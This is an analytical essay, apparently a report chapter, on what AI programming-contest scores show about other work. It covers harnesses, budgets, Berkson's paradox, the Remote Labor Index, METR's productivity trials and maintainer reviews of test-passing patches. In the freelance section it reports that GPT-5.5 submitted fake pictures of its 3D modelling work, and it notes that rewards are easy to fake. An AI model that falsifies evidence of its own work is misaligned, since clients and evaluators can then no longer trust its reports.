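Feedback helped less on the problems from the 2025 ICPC World Finals. Nano-CC solved an average of 8.6 after one round and eventually reached 9.4, while Ultra-CC went from 9.0 to 9.6 and stopped improving after the second round. Ficek and colleagues suggest that the gains were smaller because the ICPC judge only accepts or rejects a program, whereas IOI scores show which subtasks it solved. Both final averages are above the gold cutoff of nine, but they leave out the penalty time that the ICPC adds for rejected programs. A problem that the system solved in the second round would already have ten rejections, or 200 minutes of penalty time.

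### One model in several harnesses

Commercial coding agents are harnesses too. Li and colleagues compared their own system, Solvita, with several others on 165 problems from CodeContests:

| Harness | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None, one answer | 40.0% | 44.9% |
| AlphaCodium (open source) | 60.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 70.9% | 80.0% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | 81.8% | 70.3% |
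| Solvita | 82.4% | 80.6% |

Every score in the table is labelled pass@1 because each system submits one final program. But a harness may have called the model many times, run tests and rewritten the code before submitting it, so two systems with the same label may have had different budgets.

Each of the two commercial harnesses worked best with its own company's model. Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-5.4 by five points with no harness but trailed it by 12 points in Codex CLI. With either model, Solvita solved one more problem out of 165 than the better commercial harness. Solvita uses a memory built from thousands of past contest problems, some of which may resemble the test problems. Without that memory, it solved 67.7% of the test problems with GPT-5.4.

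A harness does not always improve a model's score. Wang and colleagues tested four harnesses with the ordinary version of DeepSeek V3.2, which solved 25.8% of their LiveCodeBench Pro problems without one. AlphaCodium lowered the score to 24.5%, while their own CP-Agent raised it to 48.5%. CP-Agent lets the model test ideas by running short programs. It also creates extra tests by running 16 slow, simple solutions on new inputs, and keeps a test only if at least nine of the solutions agree on the answer.

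The reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2 scored 58.1% without a harness, so on this benchmark better training raised the score more than CP-Agent did. On ICPC-Eval, where models had five attempts with feedback, the two approaches tied at 33.9%. CP-Agent did little for a weak model, which still has to think of a better program after tests expose a wrong one. It raised GPT-4o's score on LiveCodeBench Pro only from 5.4% to 10.2%.

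### Contests with a price on tokens

The experiments above mostly count programs and submissions, but Zhou and colleagues gave each AI agent 20 million credits to spend on a set of 12 problems from the USA Computing Olympiad. Tokens cost credits in proportion to their commercial price. Each test run cost 10 credits, and each hint cost 500 to 1,500. An agent had to stop when its credits ran out. Problems were worth 1 to 10 points depending on difficulty, for a maximum total of 54. If agents tied, the one that had spent fewer credits won.

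The models date from 2025, so their scores are out of date, but the comparison shows that counting the credits spent can change which model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 14.0 points and spent 13.8 million credits. GPT-5-Codex averaged 9.4 points but spent 4.7 million credits, so it earned about twice as many points per credit. Gemini tried more problems and submitted more freely, while GPT-5-Codex mostly attempted problems it was likely to solve. GPT-5-Codex's best single score was 29, ten points above Gemini's best.

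The small penalty for rejected programs also favoured guessing. Each rejection added 100 credits to the tie-break total and didn't count towards the spending limit. Gemini's average penalty of about 4,100 credits therefore represents about 41 rejections, and equals 0.03% of what it spent on tokens. At the ICPC, 41 rejections could add 820 minutes to a team's penalty time.

Zhou and colleagues also changed the budget for one of the four contests:

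| Credit limit | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 8.3 | 4.3 |
| 20 million | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| 40 million | 13.0 | 4.3 |

The researchers conclude that the best agents lacked ability, not credits, because doubling the budget didn't help. Gemini's results fit that conclusion, but GPT-5-Codex's don't, because a larger budget should not have cut its score by almost two thirds. It also scored between 3.7 and 5.7 when the researchers changed only the price of tests or hints, so the 12.0 may have been lucky. The scores with changed budgets are averages of only three runs, which is too few for an agent whose results vary this much.

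Another experiment compared groups of Codex agents on both score and time. A group that did as much as possible in parallel finished quickly but scored only 3, because messages between the agents used up much of the budget. Agents that worked one after another scored 8 but took 300 minutes. A group that adjusted its approach to the remaining budget also scored 8, in much less time.

### What a contest report should disclose

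To compare scores from two years, readers need to know what else changed between them. These experiments suggest that a contest report should include:

- **The model:** its exact version, any training aimed at contests, the date its training data ended and its score with one program per problem.
- **The harness:** how it chose programs, what feedback it received and which past contests its developers used to tune it. Releasing the code would be better still.
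- **The budget:** the number of programs written, submissions made, tokens used (including those spent on judging programs), processor-hours and total cost. Prices change, so the cost alone is not enough.
- **The variation:** the number of runs, the range of scores and whether the developers chose which run to report.
- **Scores at several budgets:** at least one program, the contest's submission limit and every program submitted. A single budget would give a misleading comparison of Nano-CC and Ultra-CC.

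Even full disclosure would not correct for changes in problem difficulty. To correct for those, developers should run last year's system, unchanged and without internet access, on this year's problems.

Suppose a system scored 450 last year and its successor scored 500 this year. If the old system scores 420 on the new problems, the improvement is 80 points, not 50. The developers could also test the new model with the old harness and budget. If that combination scored 450 on the new problems, the new model would account for 30 of the 80 points, and the new harness and budget for the other 50. The split is approximate because some harnesses suit one model better than another.

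NVIDIA's report on the 2026 IOI comes closest to this standard, although total processor-hours would be more useful than the peak number of processors. Other companies could publish the number of programs, tokens and processor-hours without revealing methods they may want to keep secret.

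## Whether contest scores predict other programming work

Even a fully documented contest score covers only contest problems, and employers pay programmers for other things. The warehouse problem states the weight limit, the form of the input and the exact number to print. A programmer at a real warehouse might start from a manager's complaint that loading takes too long, and would have to find out what the manager wants before writing anything. Contests leave out at least five parts of that job:

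- Requirements can be incomplete or contradictory, and the programmer has to notice.
- New code must fit into existing software, which can run to more than a million lines. A contest program starts from an empty file.
- Somebody will have to repair and extend the code for years. A contest program has done its work once the judge accepts it.
- Colleagues and customers ask for changes, disagree, and review each other's work.
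- Other programmers must be able to read the code. A contest judge accepts a program full of meaningless variable names if its output is right.

Two tasks can look very different and still depend on the same ability, so it is a guess that any difference listed above makes contest scores less predictive of other programming work, and each guess needs evidence. People have moved from contests into programming jobs for decades, and the oldest evidence is about them.

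### Contest winners at Google

In a talk that drew attention in 2015, Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, said the company had applied machine learning to its hiring records and found that winning programming contests was a negative factor for job performance. *Berkson's paradox* (2015), a short statistical note, reports Norvig's suggestion that this may be because winners are used to producing a solution fast and moving on.

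Norvig later withdrew the claim. The correlation had appeared in a small initial data set and vanished when Google gathered more data. He concluded instead that anyone who examines many rare events will find some spurious correlations, and can then make up a story about them.

*No, programming competitions don't produce bad engineers* (Furrow, 2017) describes other weaknesses in the study. Furrow, a former engineering lead for Google's contest Code Jam, dates the study to the mid-2000s. He says it recorded only whether employees had taken part in contests, so the winner of a major tournament got the same label as someone who had lost a regional round. The model also combined many overlapping features, which made the score for any single one hard to interpret. Furrow had once worked on an advertising model that predicted a lower chance of a click when the user and the advertiser were both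 in Germany. This may have offset another feature, such as a German user seeing a German word, that had raised the prediction too much.

### How hiring can reverse a correlation

Even a solid negative correlation among Google's employees would not have shown that contest skill hurts job performance, because Google had chosen those employees partly for their contest skill. Suppose 400 people apply to a company, 100 of each type below, and the company hires anyone who is strong in at least one respect.

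| Contest skill | Other skill | Applicants | Hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 100 | 100 |
| High | Low | 100 | 100 |
| Low | High | 100 | 100 |
| Low | Low | 100 | 0 |

The two skills are uncorrelated among the 400 applicants. Half of the people with high contest skill have high other skill, and so do half of the people with low contest skill. The company turned away everyone who was weak in both, so among the 300 people it hired, half of those with high contest skill have high other skill, but all of those with low contest skill do. The correlation among employees is therefore −0.5.

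Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. The note of that name gives the example of a university that scores applicants from 0 to 100 on contests and on jobs and admits those who total at least 150. If the two scores are independent and evenly spread, their correlation among admitted students is again −0.5.

Bernhardsson (2015), in *Norvig's claim that programming competitions correlate negatively with being good on the job*, applied this explanation to Google and simulated applicants whose contest skill and job skill had a slight positive correlation. The correlation among employees stayed positive, at almost 0.2, when the company hired perfectly, but became negative when the company gave contests too much weight. The right response would have been to give contests less weight, not to avoid contestants. An employer who can't observe job skill directly should still give positive weight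 to any measure that correlates with it.

Furrow's career suggests that Google gave contests too much weight in hiring in the early 2000s. Furrow got an internship there after one phone interview, with a physics degree, a good finish in Code Jam and no experience.

Norvig had described a similar oddity in a 2009 interview, which *Interviewing* (2010) reprints. Google's interviewers scored candidates from one to four, and one of the best predictors of success among its hires was having received a one, the lowest score, from some interviewer. This was presumably because a candidate with such a score needed unusual strengths elsewhere to be hired.

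Studies of contestants' later careers are harder to find than arguments about Norvig's remark. In 2021, Arpa, a Codeforces blogger, planned to survey competitive programmers about their jobs for a symposium at the World Finals in Moscow. Such a survey could show what contestants find difficult at work, but not whether they do better than colleagues who never competed. A stronger study would follow everyone who entered an ICPC regional contest, including those employers rejected, and compare their later work with that of classmates who had similar grades.

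Even good data on human contestants would be an uncertain guide to AI systems. An AI system can win a contest without being able to open a file, remember yesterday's instructions or notice that a drawing looks wrong. Students who reach the World Finals can do all three, as can nearly every job applicant, so employers rarely test for these abilities.

### Freelance projects, 2025 and 2026

In autumn 2025, a month after OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems at the World Finals, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) reported that the best AI agent tested completed only 2.5% of a set of freelance projects.

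The index contains 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers on the website Upwork had done for clients. Each has a written brief, input files and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compare the AI's work with the professional's, and the AI succeeds if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good. The evaluators agreed about 94% of the time.

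Manus, the most successful agent, completed six projects. GPT-5 completed four, although it had written the accepted programs for eleven of the twelve World Finals problems. Many of the failures were of a kind that no programming contest could reveal:

| Problem with the AI's work | Share of submissions |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete | 35.7% |
| Corrupt or unusable files | 17.6% |
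| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The evaluation also gives some support to the guess about unclear requirements. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. The index tests that guess only partially, because the briefs contained enough information to finish the job and the researchers excluded projects that involved talking to the client.

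Most of the index covers work other than programming, such as architecture, animation, audio and product design. It leaves out back-end development, the part of software that users don't see, because evaluators could not easily judge it on a website. Agents did some things well, including writing code for interactive data visualisations. The 2.5% figure is therefore good evidence that contest skill did not bring general professional competence, but weak evidence about software jobs.

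The results also depend on how work is measured. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* contrasts the index with an OpenAI benchmark that gave far more favourable results at about the same time. According to Mazeika and colleagues, OpenAI's benchmark covers narrower tasks that many professions share, such as writing and web search, and models were already close to human level on those.

Scores on the index then rose quickly:

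| Date | Agent or model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% each |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the November scores from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The rise came from the agents' setup as well as from better models. The Decoder reports that in July each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional applications. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client might, and the first then revised it. The systems that did well in contests had also used elaborate harnesses and a lot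 of computing, so the October comparison probably exaggerated the gap between contests and freelance work.

The Chinese outlet 新智元 (2026), in *AI打工大排行*, adds that Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. US export controls interrupted Fable 5's test after 218 projects, but it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. On this index, unlike in some kinds of programming, the projects that took people longest were not reliably the hardest for AI.

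The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with AI ones, which overstated GPT-5.5's score almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted fake pictures of its work, which an evaluator could detect only by opening the 3D model itself. Much of the work on this index lacks the cheap and nearly reliable judging that contest problems have.

In July 2026, OpenAI's systems beat all the human finalists in both AtCoder divisions, including the more open-ended heuristic one, while the best agent on the index failed at more than four fifths of the projects. Understanding AI reported those wins but cautioned that human programmers weren't obsolete yet. It also reported that OpenAI's models had not been good enough to enter the algorithm division a year earlier.

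### Experienced developers in their own projects

A trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, came closer to ordinary software work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. These were large, established projects, averaging 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours on average, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each one. The researchers then estimated

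$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

after adjusting for how long the developers had expected each task to take.

The developers had forecast that AI would reduce the time they spent on tasks by 24%, while experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively. Tasks instead took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. After the trial, the developers still believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

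The result fits the guess that large codebases are a separate difficulty, but it does not isolate that cause. Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, many of them specific to this setting. The developers knew their code extremely well, so an assistant had little to add. The trial also measured how much AI helped experts, not what AI could do alone. The developers mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, while the estimated contest rating of 2724 from the same period was for OpenAI's o3. The trial is therefore evidence about early-2025 coding tools in general, not about how well a model with a high contest rating does other programming work.

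METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, AI this time reduced the time per task by 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

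METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because selection distorted this study as well. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

In a hypothetical case, a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two, which cuts the total from 20 hours to 14.8, a saving of 26%. If the developer leaves those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

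Asking people directly avoids this problem, but they may badly misjudge their own speed, as developers did in the first trial. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing between 1.4 and 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. The reported gain in value is smaller partly because people use AI for extra tasks that are quick but not very important, such as building a dashboard for their data.

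In answer to one of the value questions, the median respondent recalled a multiple of 1.3 for March 2025, when the first trial, which found a slowdown, was under way. This difference is a reason for caution, although both results could be right because the groups were different. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier misjudgement, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could check public work for only two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

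AI tools very likely helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but nobody has a precise estimate of how much more. These studies do not show that contest progress led to a particular gain in productivity, or that it led to none.

### Patches that pass the tests

Researchers have tested the guess about quality more directly than the others, using SWE-bench Verified's repair tasks from real software projects. As Epoch AI explains, a model receives the code as it was before the repair and a description of the problem, then writes a patch (a set of changes). Separate tests check that the patch fixes the problem and that it breaks nothing else. Epoch AI estimates that between 5% and 10% of the tasks are flawed. Unlike contests, the benchmark uses existing code and real requests, but it still scores solutions automatically, as contests do.

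METR (2026) asked four people who maintain three of these projects to review AI-written patches as usual, without knowing who or what had written them. The patches came from five models that had each attempted 95 tasks. Because maintainers can be inconsistent, METR also had them review 47 of the original human patches. The projects had accepted all 47 years earlier, but the maintainers approved only 68% of them. METR therefore counted a model with a 34% approval rate as reaching 50% of the human standard.

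Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have merged only about half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all the tasks, the models' success rate was 24 percentage points lower under human review than under automatic tests. Some rejected patches had bad style or ignored the project's conventions. Others had errors that the tests missed, either breaking unrelated code or not properly fixing the original problem.

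GPT-5, one of the best contest models of 2025, passed the automatic tests on 61 of the 95 tasks, almost as many as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which passed 63. But its code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models. It wrote these patches at about the time of its success at the ICPC in Baku, where code quality does not affect the score.

METR does not interpret the rejections as a fixed limit on the models' ability. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer normally reads the reviewer's comments and tries again. Better instructions might have prevented many of the style problems. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the study also leaves larger changes untested. It did not follow any patch after the review, so any conclusion about maintenance is still mostly a guess.

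The reasons for rejection changed from one model to the next. Claude Opus 4 got only slightly more patches approved than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and were rejected for poor code instead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Three models from one company are a small sample, and none is newer than September 2025.

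### When two scores rise together

A more systematic check would compare many models' contest scores with their scores on software tasks. The correlation would almost certainly be high, because both kinds of score have risen steeply since 2024. That alone would not show that skill at one task transfers to the other. In this invented example, two companies each release a model every year:

| Year | Model | Contest problems solved | Software repairs completed |
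|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 20% | 30% |
| 1 | B | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | C | 45% | 55% |
| 2 | D | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | E | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | F | 80% | 70% |

The correlation between contest and repair scores across the six models is 0.89, but only because both rose from year to year. Within each year, the model that is better at contests is worse at repairs.

More generally, let t be a model's release date, and let u and v be its particular strengths at contests and at software work:

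$$\text{contest score} = at + u, \qquad \text{work score} = bt + v$$

If the date accounts for 90% of the variation in each score, the correlation between the scores will be 0.9 even if the remaining variation in one is unrelated to the remaining variation in the other. Larger training runs, better data and more computing at test time could all raise both scores.

Comparing models released at about the same time removes most of this effect. The few available comparisons suggest a loose connection. StepFun's model did far better on LiveCodeBench than on the longer command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were nearly level at passing tests on real repairs but not in the quality of their code. Even a benchmark meant to resemble real coding can be a poor guide to broader work. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* lists scores on FrontierCode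 2.0, a coding benchmark, for three models that also have scores on the freelance index:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | About 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | About 21% |

Fable 5.2 leads on both measures. It is less than four points ahead of Opus 5.5 in coding but completed almost twice as many freelance projects. Three models are too few for a meaningful correlation.

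An experiment would be better evidence than more such comparisons. Training on worked contest solutions more than doubled the IOI score of a small NVIDIA model. Researchers could test a model on real software repairs before and after such training to see how much contest practice helps with other work. They would also need a control model that got the same amount of training on something else.

Forecasters could use contest scores to predict later progress in other programming work even if no skill transfers from contests to that work, as long as the same developments drive progress in both.

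### Contests as an early indicator

The case for contests as an early sign of wider ability looks much stronger in December 2026 than a year earlier. Problem C in Baku, which Gemini solved with known techniques, was a linear program. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated solution to one of the main open questions about linear programming, as Huiberts (2026) describes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, which means that the number of arithmetic steps stays manageable however many digits the input numbers have.

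In October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can do even slightly better than the standard approximations unless P equals NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, a specialist on the conjecture, thinks the proof contains a completely new construction. Nothing in the Baku results had demonstrated that kind of originality, but the proof came within 13 months of them.

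A research proof in this field is much like a contest problem because the question is precise, the answer is right or wrong, and software can often check it. OpenAI produced a version of the Unique Games proof for Lean, a program that verifies proofs line by line. Contest skill was therefore most likely to carry over to this kind of work. AI systems also succeeded at the mathematical olympiad in the same years, so programming contest scores were not the only results that could have predicted success with research proofs.

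Models improved at contests before they improved at work with no automatic judge, probably because of how developers train them. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a contest judge can supply millions of them quickly. Rewards for a good floor plan or a readable patch are slower to collect and easier to fake, as GPT-5.5's false pictures show. If so, models improve at harder-to-score work as developers find ways to give useful feedback on it.

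Contests may have looked like an early indicator only because they are easier for AI, since AI will pass an easier test first. The Rasch model can be used to estimate the gap, because it measures ability and difficulty in the same units. A success rate of p puts a system ln(p/(1 − p)) units above the difficulty of a typical task. Success rates of 2.5%, 16.1% and 41.3% on freelance projects therefore put a system 3.7, 1.7 and 0.4 units below the difficulty of a typical project. A system that solved 90% of contest problems at the start of that period would have been 2.2 units above their difficulty. Contests would then have been about six units easier for AI than freelance projects, and steady progress would take it past contests first and then towards freelance projects, even with no special link between them.

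These numbers also show why 2.5% was easy to misread. Near the bottom of the scale, a large gain in ability adds only a few percentage points. Mazeika and colleagues had noticed in 2025 that evaluators generally preferred the newer models' work to the older ones', even though nearly all of it failed, so the models were already making progress that the headline score barely reflected.

Contest results were a poor measure of the work AI could do in 2025, but a fairly good warning that it would soon be able to do more. Forecasters could not have worked out from a perfect ICPC score how soon AI would manage paid work, because nobody knew in September 2025 how much harder that work was for AI than contests. A prediction that agents would handle most freelance projects within a year would have been wrong, since the best had reached only 41.3% after 14 months. It would have been a bigger mistake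 to take the 2.5% as proof that contest results were irrelevant to paid work.
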